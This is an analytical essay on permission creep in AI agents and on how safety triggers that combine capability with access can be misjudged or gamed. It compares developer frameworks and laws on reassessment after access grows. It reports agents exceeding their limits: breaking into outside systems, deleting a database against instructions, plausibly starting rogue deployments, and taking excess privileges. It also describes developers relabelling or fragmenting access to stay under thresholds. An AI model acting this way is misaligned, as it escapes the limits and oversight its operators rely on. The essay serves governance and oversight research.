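# Permission creep and the gaming of AI safety triggers that combine capability with access

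## Capability, access and triggers that require both

Permission creep is the gradual growth of what an AI system may use and do, through changes that are each too small to prompt a new safety review. For example, a team might let a coding assistant read one more repository, then run its own tests, then merge small fixes without waiting for a colleague. Each step saves time and looks harmless. This matters because some AI safety commitments apply only when a model has both enough capability and enough access to sensitive systems. If access grows unnoticed, a system can cross the access threshold without anyone applying the commitment. A developer that wants to avoid the commitment can also describe or divide access so that it seems to stay below the threshold.

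Triggers that require both capability and access derive from the *if-then commitment*. In the basic form given by the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model has capability X, its developer must delay deployment or further development until risk mitigations Y are in place. For instance, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such conditional protocols as a key part of the safety frameworks that leading developers publish. The standard form has only one condition, which concerns capability.

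The "then" part here is usually an *alignment argument*, a developer's case, supported by evidence, that its AI system will not commit sabotage or otherwise cause severe harm on its own initiative. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends that developers make "a strong argument" of this sort once their systems combine moderate autonomy with heavy reliance and extensive access. The evidence may include limits to the model's abilities, tests for deceptive tendencies, monitoring of its work, and code review that leaves it few chances to tamper.

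### What access consists of

The vocabulary comes largely from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing about how people might lose control of AI systems, distinguish what is inside a system from what its surroundings allow. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity available to the system for affecting the world, such as an internet connection, a code runner or a channel for prompting other AI systems. A *permission* authorises the system to use its capabilities through those affordances.

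In their example, an AI system may be able to reach and read a social media site but have no authorisation to publish there. Or it may have authorisation to publish but no connection to the site, in which case the authorisation has no effect until someone adds the connection. A change to either the connection or the authorisation can therefore allow an action that was previously blocked. An engineer who adds a network connection for an unrelated purpose may activate a permission that a colleague granted months ago and forgot.

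Stix and colleagues add the *deployment context*, meaning the intended use together with the environment in which the system runs. They compare two systems in the same military environment, one that transliterates archival documents and one that takes part in targeting. Only the targeting system is in what they call a high-stakes context, where a malfunction could have severe effects and could spread before anyone has time to respond. They list AI research and development as a high-stakes environment, along with critical infrastructure and the military. Permission to merge code therefore matters much more in the codebase that trains a company's next model than in a repository of office scripts. From here on, *access* means affordances and permissions taken together in the setting where the system works.

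Access changes what a system can do without changing the system. To make this precise, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, distinguish three senses of "capability":

- *Absolute capabilities* are all the behaviours a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot saved in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat.
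- *Contextual capabilities* are the behaviours it could exhibit right now, with the affordances it has. The stored chatbot has none, and a model that could browse the web has no contextual capability to browse until it has a connection.
- *Reachable capabilities* are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could obtain from where it stands. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers, but can browse, could find an online calculator and add them that way.

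Contextual capabilities are thus a subset of reachable ones, which are a subset of absolute ones. When a developer grants new access, the two inner sets grow towards the absolute set, which doesn't change. A capability test run with good prompting and good tools is meant to measure the absolute set, so it should give the same result before and after the grant, and anyone who watches only the test scores will miss the change.

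A model's access can grow by accident. Anthropic (2026) described four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. On a properly isolated machine, the same models would have had the same skills but could not have reached any outside system.

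Someone approving a request is most likely to overlook the reachable set. Stix and colleagues point out that a system with access to cloud account creation and credential management can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. That access may be a single entry on a list of tools, but it extends to everything the system could go on to obtain.

However, capability and access overlap somewhat. Sharkey and colleagues count system prompts and retrieval databases (stores of documents that a model consults as it works) as parts of the AI system because they change what it can do. A model with no skill at cyberattacks may gain some if its system prompt contains the manual for an attack tool. Connecting an agent to a new document store can therefore increase both its capability and its access.

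### The trigger, stated formally

A *conjunctive trigger* is a rule that imposes an obligation only when a capability condition and an access condition are both met. Let C stand for the system's capability and A for its access, and let c* and a* be the thresholds that the rule sets for each. Then:

**The obligation applies if and only if C ≥ c* and A ≥ a*.**

Capability has many dimensions, and access is a bundle of tools, rights and settings with no natural unit, so in practice "≥" means that somebody has judged that a description fits. The obligation is still absent whenever C < c* *or* A < a*, so a developer whose model is plainly above c* can owe nothing if the model's access is judged to be low.

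A coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software with little step-by-step direction, can have different levels of access. With low access, for example, it works on a copy of one repository on an isolated machine, and a person reads every change before it leaves that machine. With high access, it has working credentials and is allowed to merge code, without prior approval, into the software that trains the developer's next model.

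A weak agent on the isolated machine does not set off the trigger, and hardly anyone would want it to. If the same agent gets merge rights, it can do damage, but the trigger stays off because C < c*. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. They class such an event as a "deviation", which does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. The ordinary remedies are backups and code review. The weak agent cannot design a subtle flaw, hide it from reviewers and keep it in place until it matters, which is the kind of harm that an alignment argument is about.

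A strong agent on the isolated machine may be able to write a hidden backdoor, but its code cannot be merged without a person's approval, so A < a* and again no obligation arises. This conclusion depends on the quality of the review. If the agent writes flaws that its reviewer cannot spot, the approval step is a formality, and the agent's access is higher than documented. Both conditions hold only when the strong agent also receives the merge rights, and the developer must then provide its argument.

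Anthropic reasons similarly about its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's position in February of that year, rates catastrophic sabotage as very unlikely if models cannot reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely review all their work. It rates such sabotage as highly plausible if models routinely run significant technical workflows with very little oversight. Capability and access both change between these two examples. The report later separates them when it explains why Anthropic is less concerned about most of its other models than about Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable. Some are much less capable and some have far fewer affordances for causing harm, and either reason is enough. One variant, trained to refuse fewer requests so that staff can test for dangerous knowledge, does not generally run in the company's coding tool or get comparable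 opportunities for sabotage, and Anthropic gave it only a brief assessment based on behavioural tests. The company also judged that some of its models already met the combined threshold.

### The case for an access condition

Serious harm of this kind requires both capability and access, and a rule that tests for only one will also cover systems that pose little danger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an outside evaluator's assessment of the AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, sorts its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. Capability roughly corresponds to means. Access provides much of the opportunity, though METR also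 uses that heading for the safeguards that might stop an attempt. A trigger that requires both capability and access can then be read as putting the questions in a sensible order. Once means and opportunity are both present, the developer has to show why motive is absent or why an attempt would fail.

Assessing these risks also takes a lot of work. The sabotage section of Anthropic's February report runs to about 45 pages. It defends four claims about the model's behaviour and abilities, describes the company's safeguards, and examines eight separate pathways to disaster, from poisoned training data to manipulated decisions inside governments. Requiring this for every capable model in every setting would take up the time of the few people able to do it well, and much of their analysis would concern agents that could not hurt anyone. The Carnegie Endowment primer argues similarly that a well-drawn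 capability commitment spares models that do not pose the risk. An access condition also spares deployments where a capable model lacks the access to cause harm.

Requiring both capability and access before demanding a safety case saves less work than it seems to, though. Anthropic's policy allows the case against sabotage to be fairly simple while the risk is merely plausible, and to grow as the risk becomes harder to rule out. If a short argument is enough for a confined agent, requiring none saves little work. Sharkey and colleagues propose a sliding scale, on which the amount of auditing rises with absolute capabilities and with affordances, and an expansion of affordances is itself a reason to audit. Under such a scale, a developer can't avoid all scrutiny by keeping either capability or access below a threshold. The conjunctive trigger, however, makes it clear whether a developer owes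 anything, so it is easier to write into a policy and to enforce.

The other main reason to include access in a trigger is that nobody knows exactly where to set c*. Stix and colleagues find no consensus on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, which component skills those capabilities require, or at what level they become dangerous. Researchers disagree, for example, over whether a system would need to be able to copy itself. There is also no accepted way to account for several moderate capabilities that are dangerous in combination.

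Anthropic ran into this difficulty with an earlier version of its policy, which required a case about misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. This threshold depended on capability alone. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one internal test suite, and Anthropic would have ruled out that ability if the score had been below 0.6. The company also surveyed 16 of its technical staff, and none thought that the model could be made into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, but still published a sabotage report for it. In February 2026, the company acknowledged that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

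Access is easier to determine and control than capability. A developer can check whether an agent is able to merge code without approval, and can change that without retraining anything. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend acting on affordances and permissions now, by confining each system to what its task strictly needs, while the science of capability thresholds develops. They acknowledge that restrictions make a system less useful, that economic and strategic pressure to loosen them will grow as models improve, and that much more advanced systems might persuade people to grant more access or find their own way around the barriers.

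This argument is for restricting access, and it does not by itself justify excusing a capable model whose access is low. It supports the conjunctive trigger only indirectly. If c* is uncertain, a cautious rule-maker will set it low, and a low c* on its own would catch nearly every current model. Adding an access condition makes a low c* workable, because it distinguishes between models that the capability condition would treat alike. But once most frontier models are above c*, whether the trigger applies to them depends only on whether A ≥ a*, and the developer controls A and, in most cases, also measures it.

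### Growth and avoidance

The access condition can be misjudged without anyone intending it. Suppose the last formal assessment found access safely below a*. That finding, together with the capability measured at the time, is the system's *reviewed baseline*. A dozen changes follow, each useful and each too small to prompt a new review, and eventually their combined effect takes access above a* while the file still contains the old figure. Adding up the effects of the individual changes may understate the growth, because a permission and an affordance that do nothing separately can together make a new action possible, as with the social media site.

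A developer may also deliberately keep measured access below the threshold. It can *relabel* access, for instance by classing an agent's merge rights as "supervised" because a person could in principle look at the log. Or it can *fragment* access by letting one agent write code, another approve it and a third deploy it, so that no single agent reaches a* although the three together can do everything the rule was meant to catch. Both methods lower the measured value of A without changing what the systems can do. A rule about when to reassess access would catch slow growth, but it would do little against a developer that reassesses every month and measures access incorrectly.

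## What current safety frameworks and laws say about access

Suppose a developer has assessed a model and found its risks acceptable. At the time, the model could propose changes to the company's code, but a person had to approve each one. Two months later, the developer lets the same model merge code into the company's training software without approval, and gives it credentials for the computers used to train new models. Nobody has retrained the model, and it would get the same test scores as before. What must the developer now do, and by when?

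Safety frameworks and laws differ widely on access, because most tie their duties to new or more capable models and few mention permissions. They also differ in how binding they are. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each wrote their own framework and can change it. Signing the European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they meet legal duties. California's statute already binds large developers, and New York's is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

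### Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems

Of these texts, only Anthropic's policy makes access part of a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, contains a table of what it calls capability or usage thresholds. The one titled "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" is a conjunctive trigger, and it covers AI systems that meet three conditions:

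- *Reliance.* People rely on them highly.
- *Access.* They have "extensive access to sensitive assets".
- *Capability.* They have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge".

Together, these must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. It does not matter whether someone directs the systems to do this deliberately or inadvertently.

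Anthropic defines none of the key terms. "Extensive" could refer to how many systems a model can reach or how much it may do in each. "Moderate" isn't tied to a test score. In the near term, Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mostly to systems used heavily inside major AI companies, where they could manipulate how their successors are trained or the evidence on whether those successors are safe. "Sensitive assets" therefore presumably include training code and safety test results. The policy also mentions governments as a later setting.

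The reliance condition covers changes that a list of permissions would miss. If reviewers get used to a model writing good code and start approving it without reading it, the company comes to rely on the model more, even though the model's permissions haven't changed. An assessor would have to look at how people work with the model as well as at its settings.

The definition can be read in two ways. The first treats reliance, access and capability as separate requirements, so a model with deep access to a single critical repository does not meet the definition because its access is not "extensive". The second judges all three by whether they make sabotage plausible, so a single credential could count as extensive if it gave access to the training pipeline. The second reading fits the rule's purpose better and leaves less room to argue over the number of tools, but it makes the access condition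 depend on a forecast about sabotage, which nobody can check from a list of permissions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decides how to interpret it.

The definition, including its access condition, has not changed since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, but the title has. The old title, "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", described what access gives a model, while the new one describes a fault in the model itself. The changelog does not list the new title, but its entry for version 3.3 mentions minor changes of terminology.

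Anthropic considers the threshold crossed. In February, it rated the overall risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible". By August it had raised that rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

This is easily confused with a November announcement about the policy's threshold for automated research and development (R&D). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10 in which Anthropic determined that it had met that threshold, based on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Neither condition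 mentions access, so a change of permissions can cross this threshold only by speeding up research.

Crossing the misalignment threshold triggers a recommendation that the whole industry make a "strong argument" that AI systems will not commit sabotage. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following such industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, though it expects to keep meeting this one. It plans to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in its periodic Risk Reports.

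Anthropic publishes Risk Reports whether or not any model has crossed the threshold, so if new permissions pushed a model over it, the crossing alone wouldn't require a new document or set a deadline. The company's promises to delay development don't depend on access either. They apply only to models past the automated R&D threshold, and only in certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a similar model.

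### When Anthropic has to update its assessment

If the threshold sets no deadline, any duty in the example must come from the reporting rules. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The coverage date for the August 2026 report was July 15, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi. If Anthropic had widened a model's permissions on July 16, it could have left the change out of that report. It does not have to publish another until February 2027, so the public might not learn of the change for about seven months.

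Even then, the next report might not mention it. Reports must include evidence about capabilities and behaviour, the mitigations in place, and any other considerations material to the risk analysis. Access is not listed separately, so it would appear only as part of a mitigation or if Anthropic considers it material. The company does report some problems with access. The August report describes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which thezvi lists among its disclosures.

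Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of a model in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. This doesn't apply to the example, in which the model's capability is unchanged. The second is when Anthropic determines that an internally deployed model could pose risks related to misalignment or automated R&D that significantly exceed those of any model it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

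It is unclear whether a change of permissions can trigger this 30-day rule. The rule compares models with one another, and the model in the example is one of those already analysed. A model cannot exceed itself, so under a literal reading nothing is due before the next Risk Report. The policy's description of these analyses supports this reading, because it mentions a model's capabilities and propensities but not its access.

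On the other hand, the rule compares the models' *risks*, which depend on usage as well as capability, as Anthropic acknowledged in February. A model that can now merge code unsupervised could pose far more risk than the published analysis described. If the rule uses the risk as analysed for its comparison, a new analysis is due within 30 days. Past practice doesn't show which interpretation is right. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April between two Risk Reports, was about a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it would have been appropriate under either.

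Even on the stricter interpretation, the 30 days run from the day Anthropic determines that the risk has risen, not from the day it grants the permissions. If a developer never examines the effect of a change, the 30 days never begin. Determinations can also come late. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the automated R&D threshold, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it by July 15. METR was not confident of this, and Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Zinner also quotes Anthropic's admission that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. The pace of research is harder to observe than a permission, but the rule for permissions depends on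 the same kind of determination.

One clause does depend on how Anthropic uses a model. Risk Reports must cover any internal model that the company deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", whatever its test scores. A new role alone could therefore bring an existing model under this clause. However, the threshold is high, and Anthropic does not define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous". If a person still chooses the experiments while the model writes and merges all the code, the research is arguably not fully autonomous. It is also unclear whether "internal models" includes a public model that Anthropic also uses internally, although the reports cover public models anyway.

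This clause used to have a clearer deadline. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model was within the scope of its Risk Reports. Any model deployed internally for large-scale autonomous research was in scope, so giving an existing model that role could start the 30-day period. In version 3.4, the 30-day rule depends on the comparison with previously analysed models instead of on scope. The changelog entry for version 3.3 describes a refined approach to these updates but does not explain what the change means for autonomous research.

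The old deadline may still apply, but only by implication. Version 3.4 continues to class models deployed for such research as posing significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The 30-day rule uses almost the same test, so someone could reasonably argue that it covers these models. Under version 3.0, the deadline followed directly from the text.

The rule on changed mitigations is the most likely to cover the example. When a Risk Report describes a mitigation, Anthropic promises either to keep to that description or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. It also says that it should make "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. Each new report must discuss noteworthy changes since the last one and how they affect the level of risk.

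If the earlier report described human approval of code as a safeguard, letting the model merge code without approval changes a mitigation, and Anthropic has to report the change if it is noteworthy. The same applies to the new credentials if the report described limits on credentials as a safeguard. But if the model lacked credentials only because nobody had yet needed to give it any, the company could say that it had given the model a new tool and left its mitigations unchanged. Anthropic's own recommendations weaken that argument, because they list internal compartmentalisation and restriction among the ways to prevent excessive opportunities for sabotage. On that view, any limit on access that the risk assessment relied on is a mitigation, even if the report did not call it one.

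Anthropic therefore probably has to report the unsupervised merging in its next Risk Report, and may have to publish something sooner. These rules don't require it to reassess the model before granting the permissions, although the August report describes a review process before internal deployment. A change of access doesn't automatically require external review either. The policy requires that only when a significantly redacted report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with an oversight role at the company, requests it. For the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report.

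The policy's vagueness matters less if Anthropic generally acts on the purpose of its rules, as thezvi expects it to. He expects the company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hasn't. He still thinks developers should honour thresholds even when they believe a crossing shouldn't count, because that is the point of committing in advance.

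### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company mitigates it. Google DeepMind regularly tests its most powerful models for signs that they are approaching a level, and it tries to give them the kind of tools that later systems will have. Giving the model real merge rights therefore does not change the test results.

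Once a model reaches a relevant level, the company prepares a *safety case* before releasing the model generally. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Version 3 extends this practice to large-scale internal deployments for the levels that concern AI research and development. This addition is significant because a model can do serious damage inside the company before any customer uses it.

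If the model in the example is below those levels, the framework requires nothing when its permissions grow. If it has reached one of them and Google DeepMind already uses it widely, the company should already have a safety case for internal use. The framework provides for updating safety cases after deployment in light of further testing and revised threat models, but it does not list new permissions as a reason for an update and sets no deadline. "Large-scale" more naturally refers to how much the company uses the model, which might not change in the example, though one could argue that a model with merge rights across the training code is in effect a new deployment and needs a new case.

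The framework also has exploratory levels for deceptive behaviour, based on *instrumental reasoning*. They cover models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company could no longer rule out their undermining human control. A model's surroundings affect how well oversight works, so wider access might affect how the company judges the remaining risk. Here too, though, no rule requires the company to reassess that risk when access changes.

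The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, comes closer to covering the example. Its thresholds are also based on capability. A model with "High" capability in one of three areas (biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI records its findings in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. An internal group of safety leaders reviews both and then makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

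Unlike Google DeepMind, OpenAI applies its framework again for certain changes in how it deploys an existing model. It does so when a significant change means the existing reports no longer reasonably fit the deployment, and the updated deployment could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the existing safeguards do not address. OpenAI's examples of such changes are letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and adding significant new features.

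Merging code without approval could well be a significant change of this kind. A Safeguards Report that assumed human review would no longer be accurate, and OpenAI would have to repeat its process before the new deployment. But all three examples involve outside users, and the framework expressly mentions agents deployed only inside the company when they substantially advance the frontier of capability, which the model in the example does not. OpenAI could therefore argue that the rule on deployment conditions is about products, or decide that the permissions are unrelated to any of its three areas. The general wording is broad enough to include internal permissions, and a company that wanted to follow the rule's purpose would include them, but OpenAI decides whether the old reports still "reasonably" apply.

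### The European code of practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, contains the most direct answer. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Act classes as having *systemic risk*. The Act requires these providers to assess and mitigate such risks, including loss of human control over a model. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance another way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these providers with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

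Signatories write a Model Report for each such model, justifying their conclusion that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. Two of the code's examples closely fit wider permissions. One is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or *affordances*, for instance through access to additional tools. The other is a material change in how the model is used or built into AI systems.

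A developer could dispute whether merge rights materially undermine its justification. If the justification assumed that the model might get such rights and showed that the risk would still be acceptable, nothing needs updating. This seems right, since the assessment already covered the wider access. But if the justification relied on human approval of the code, removing that approval clearly undermines it, and the developer must assess the risks again and update the report.

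The deadline depends on whether the change reaches the market. A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment and the updated report before making the changed version available on the EU market. For other changes, it has a reasonable time after learning of the grounds for an update. A provider that gives customers an agent with new permissions would probably come under the stricter deadline, while one that widens permissions only for its own staff would have the vaguer one. In either case, it must give the updated report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, within five business days of completing it.

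A signatory must also provide an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last one. A developer that had steadily widened a model's access could therefore not use this exemption, even if each step was too small to require an immediate update. Of the rules in these texts, only this one seems suited to slow growth in access. However, the code also lets a provider skip the update if it is about to release a more capable model, or if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed in this way.

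The code also works partly in advance. Signatories carry out lighter evaluations at trigger points that they define themselves, and the code suggests affordances as one possible basis, along with time, computing power and stages of development. A company could decide that any grant of merge rights will trigger an evaluation, but it could also define all its trigger points in terms of computing power, in which case no grant of permissions would trigger one.

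The code is weakest on internal use, because its duties build on a law about models on the EU market. If a company sells a model and also uses it internally, a material change in the internal use seems to fall within the code's wording, but the company might object that its Model Report concerns only the risks of the model as sold. If the company has never put the model on the market, there may be no Model Report to update. The Act's rule on substantial modification does not fill this gap, because it covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, rather than general-purpose models as such.

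### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to *large frontier developers*, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

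The law requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. It does not define "substantially modified", and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to qualify. The phrase more naturally refers to changes in the model itself, such as further training, though one could argue that it also covers giving a model powerful new tools. The question hardly matters for internal permissions, such as when a developer gives its own agents merge rights, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party.

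The other part concerns internal use directly. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office. These summaries could keep the office informed about internal access, but they cover only assessments the developer has made, and the law does not require a new assessment when permissions change. If the developer grants a model merge rights and assesses nothing that quarter, it may have nothing to report about them.

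The most important effect of SB 53 may be indirect. A developer must comply with its published framework, so a voluntary promise to reassess a model after a change of access becomes enforceable if the framework contains it. Enforceability therefore depends on which document counts as the framework. Anthropic writes that it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks, and its *Voluntary Commitments* describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary safety policy and mentions a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore not be enforceable in this way. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that has stopped requiring people to approve all of a model's code cannot safely claim in public that they still do.

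New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025. The version passed by the legislature would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it on the basis of agreed amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

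The RAISE Act adds little to SB 53 in this example. It doesn't separately require developers to reassess a model when its permissions grow, so which assessments a developer must repeat depends mainly on its own framework. The Act's shorter deadline for reporting incidents helps only after something has gone wrong, and an agent that receives too much access but uses it harmlessly for months causes no incident to report.

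### The answers compared

The table below gives the most likely answer under each text for the model that gains merge rights and credentials inside its developer's company, assuming the model was properly assessed before and nothing else has changed.

| Text | Force | What the developer must do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Voluntary | Report the change if it is a noteworthy change to a described mitigation. It may also owe a separate analysis if it determines that the risk is significantly higher. | In general, the next Risk Report, up to about seven months later. For a separate analysis, 30 days after the determination. |
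| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3 | Voluntary | Probably nothing, unless the change amounts to a new large-scale internal deployment of a model at a relevant capability level. | No deadline for a change of permissions alone. Before a new large-scale deployment of such a model. |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 | Voluntary | Review the model again if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply and a capability threshold is in question. It is unclear whether internal permissions count. | Before the changed deployment. |
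| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign, but tied to binding duties under the AI Act | Reassess the risks and update the Model Report if the change materially undermines the earlier justification. Coverage of purely internal models is doubtful. | A reasonable time for internal changes. Before release for deliberate changes that reach the EU market. |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Follow its own published framework and send the state a summary of any assessment of internal risks. The law does not itself require a new assessment. | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, for summaries. |
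| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 1, 2027 | Follow its own published framework. The law does not itself require a new assessment. | No deadline for a change of permissions alone. |

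## How permissions grow without a new review

Most of the rules just described depend on a triggering event, such as a new model or a change that someone judges to be material. Permission creep seldom produces one. It consists of ordinary decisions by people trying to get work done, and each decision may be reasonable given what they know.

### From a blocked task to a new normal

Permission creep typically begins with an error message. Suppose a coding agent at an AI company is repairing a data-processing script and can't open the internal documents that explain the data format. The engineer in charge asks the owner of the document system to give the agent access. The owner knows the documents, sees nothing especially sensitive in them, and agrees. The agent finishes that afternoon, but nobody withdraws its access, since it may need the documents again. A month later, another engineer wants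 the agent to create test branches, which are separate copies of the code where changes don't affect the main version. The owner of the code sees that the agent already has access to internal documents and has caused no recorded trouble, so the new permission seems like a small further step. The last formal assessment was done before the agent had either permission, but neither owner has any reason to look it up.

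Companies that sell agent software warn their customers about the same sequence. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, lists as a common mistake widening an agent's permissions whenever it hits an access error, without checking whether it should have that access. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a team that gives an agent broad read access because the first use seems to involve only reading. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it grants write access that is broader than it intended, and moves on. Neither company gives figures, but Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a way to measure how much access agents keep after they last need it.

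Access can also widen without anyone granting more of it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures between people and agents, including cases where a permission outlasts the conditions under which the user gave it. In one case, users had let Apple's voice assistant, Siri, listen for the phrase "Hey Siri", and Apple faced allegations that it also captured conversations when nobody had said the phrase and passed the data to advertisers. Apple paid $95 million to settle without admitting liability. A coding agent's permission to "run tests" could widen in a similar way if engineers later added tests that use live systems.

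Granting access is easier than withdrawing it, mainly because an engineer complains when too little access stops a task, while too much goes unnoticed because everything still works. Someone who removes an old permission might break a process they have never heard of and get blamed that day, whereas leaving it in place will probably have no consequences for them. The available tools make this worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state from one task to the next, finds mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them as circumstances change or letting them expire. This is a problem for agents that run for months, but not for those whose permissions reset after every task.

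Asking a person to approve each step may not limit the growth of permissions much either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been sensible, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but people who nearly always approve are likely to miss a request they should refuse. The same paper cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a tool with more privileges than they needed in over 30% of cases. Such choices make excess permissions harder to identify and remove later. AWS recommends trimming permissions to fit what the logs show an agent using, but if an agent uses the stronger tool when a weaker one would do, the logs make the stronger permission look necessary.

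There may also be nobody responsible for an agent's total permissions. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used safety frameworks, risk reports and laws to reconstruct how a typical frontier developer governs its internal coding agents. They could identify the controls that enforce limits, such as sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) and lists of allowed commands, but not who writes and updates the policies behind those controls. The only later check is code review, which looks at one change at a time. They also found a named role with authority to widen a deployment temporarily before an audit, but none with authority to narrow one. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that developers may well have people in these roles and not have disclosed them.

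Even a diligent owner of one system can't see an agent's total access from that system alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes two things that a review of individual permissions can miss. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it, and an agent's reach may depend on other agents it can influence. Microsoft adds that teams often can't tell whether an agent is acting under its own identity, a user's, or a mixture of both. If it borrows a user's access, a list of its own account's permissions won't include everything it can do.

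Researchers who study accidents call this shifting standard of comparison *normalisation of deviance*. A practice that violates safety norms comes to seem normal because nothing goes wrong. The term comes from research on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had documented erosion of the seals in the booster rockets for years, and NASA took each flight that survived as evidence that the shuttle was safe. By the night before the launch, the engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that flying was unsafe.

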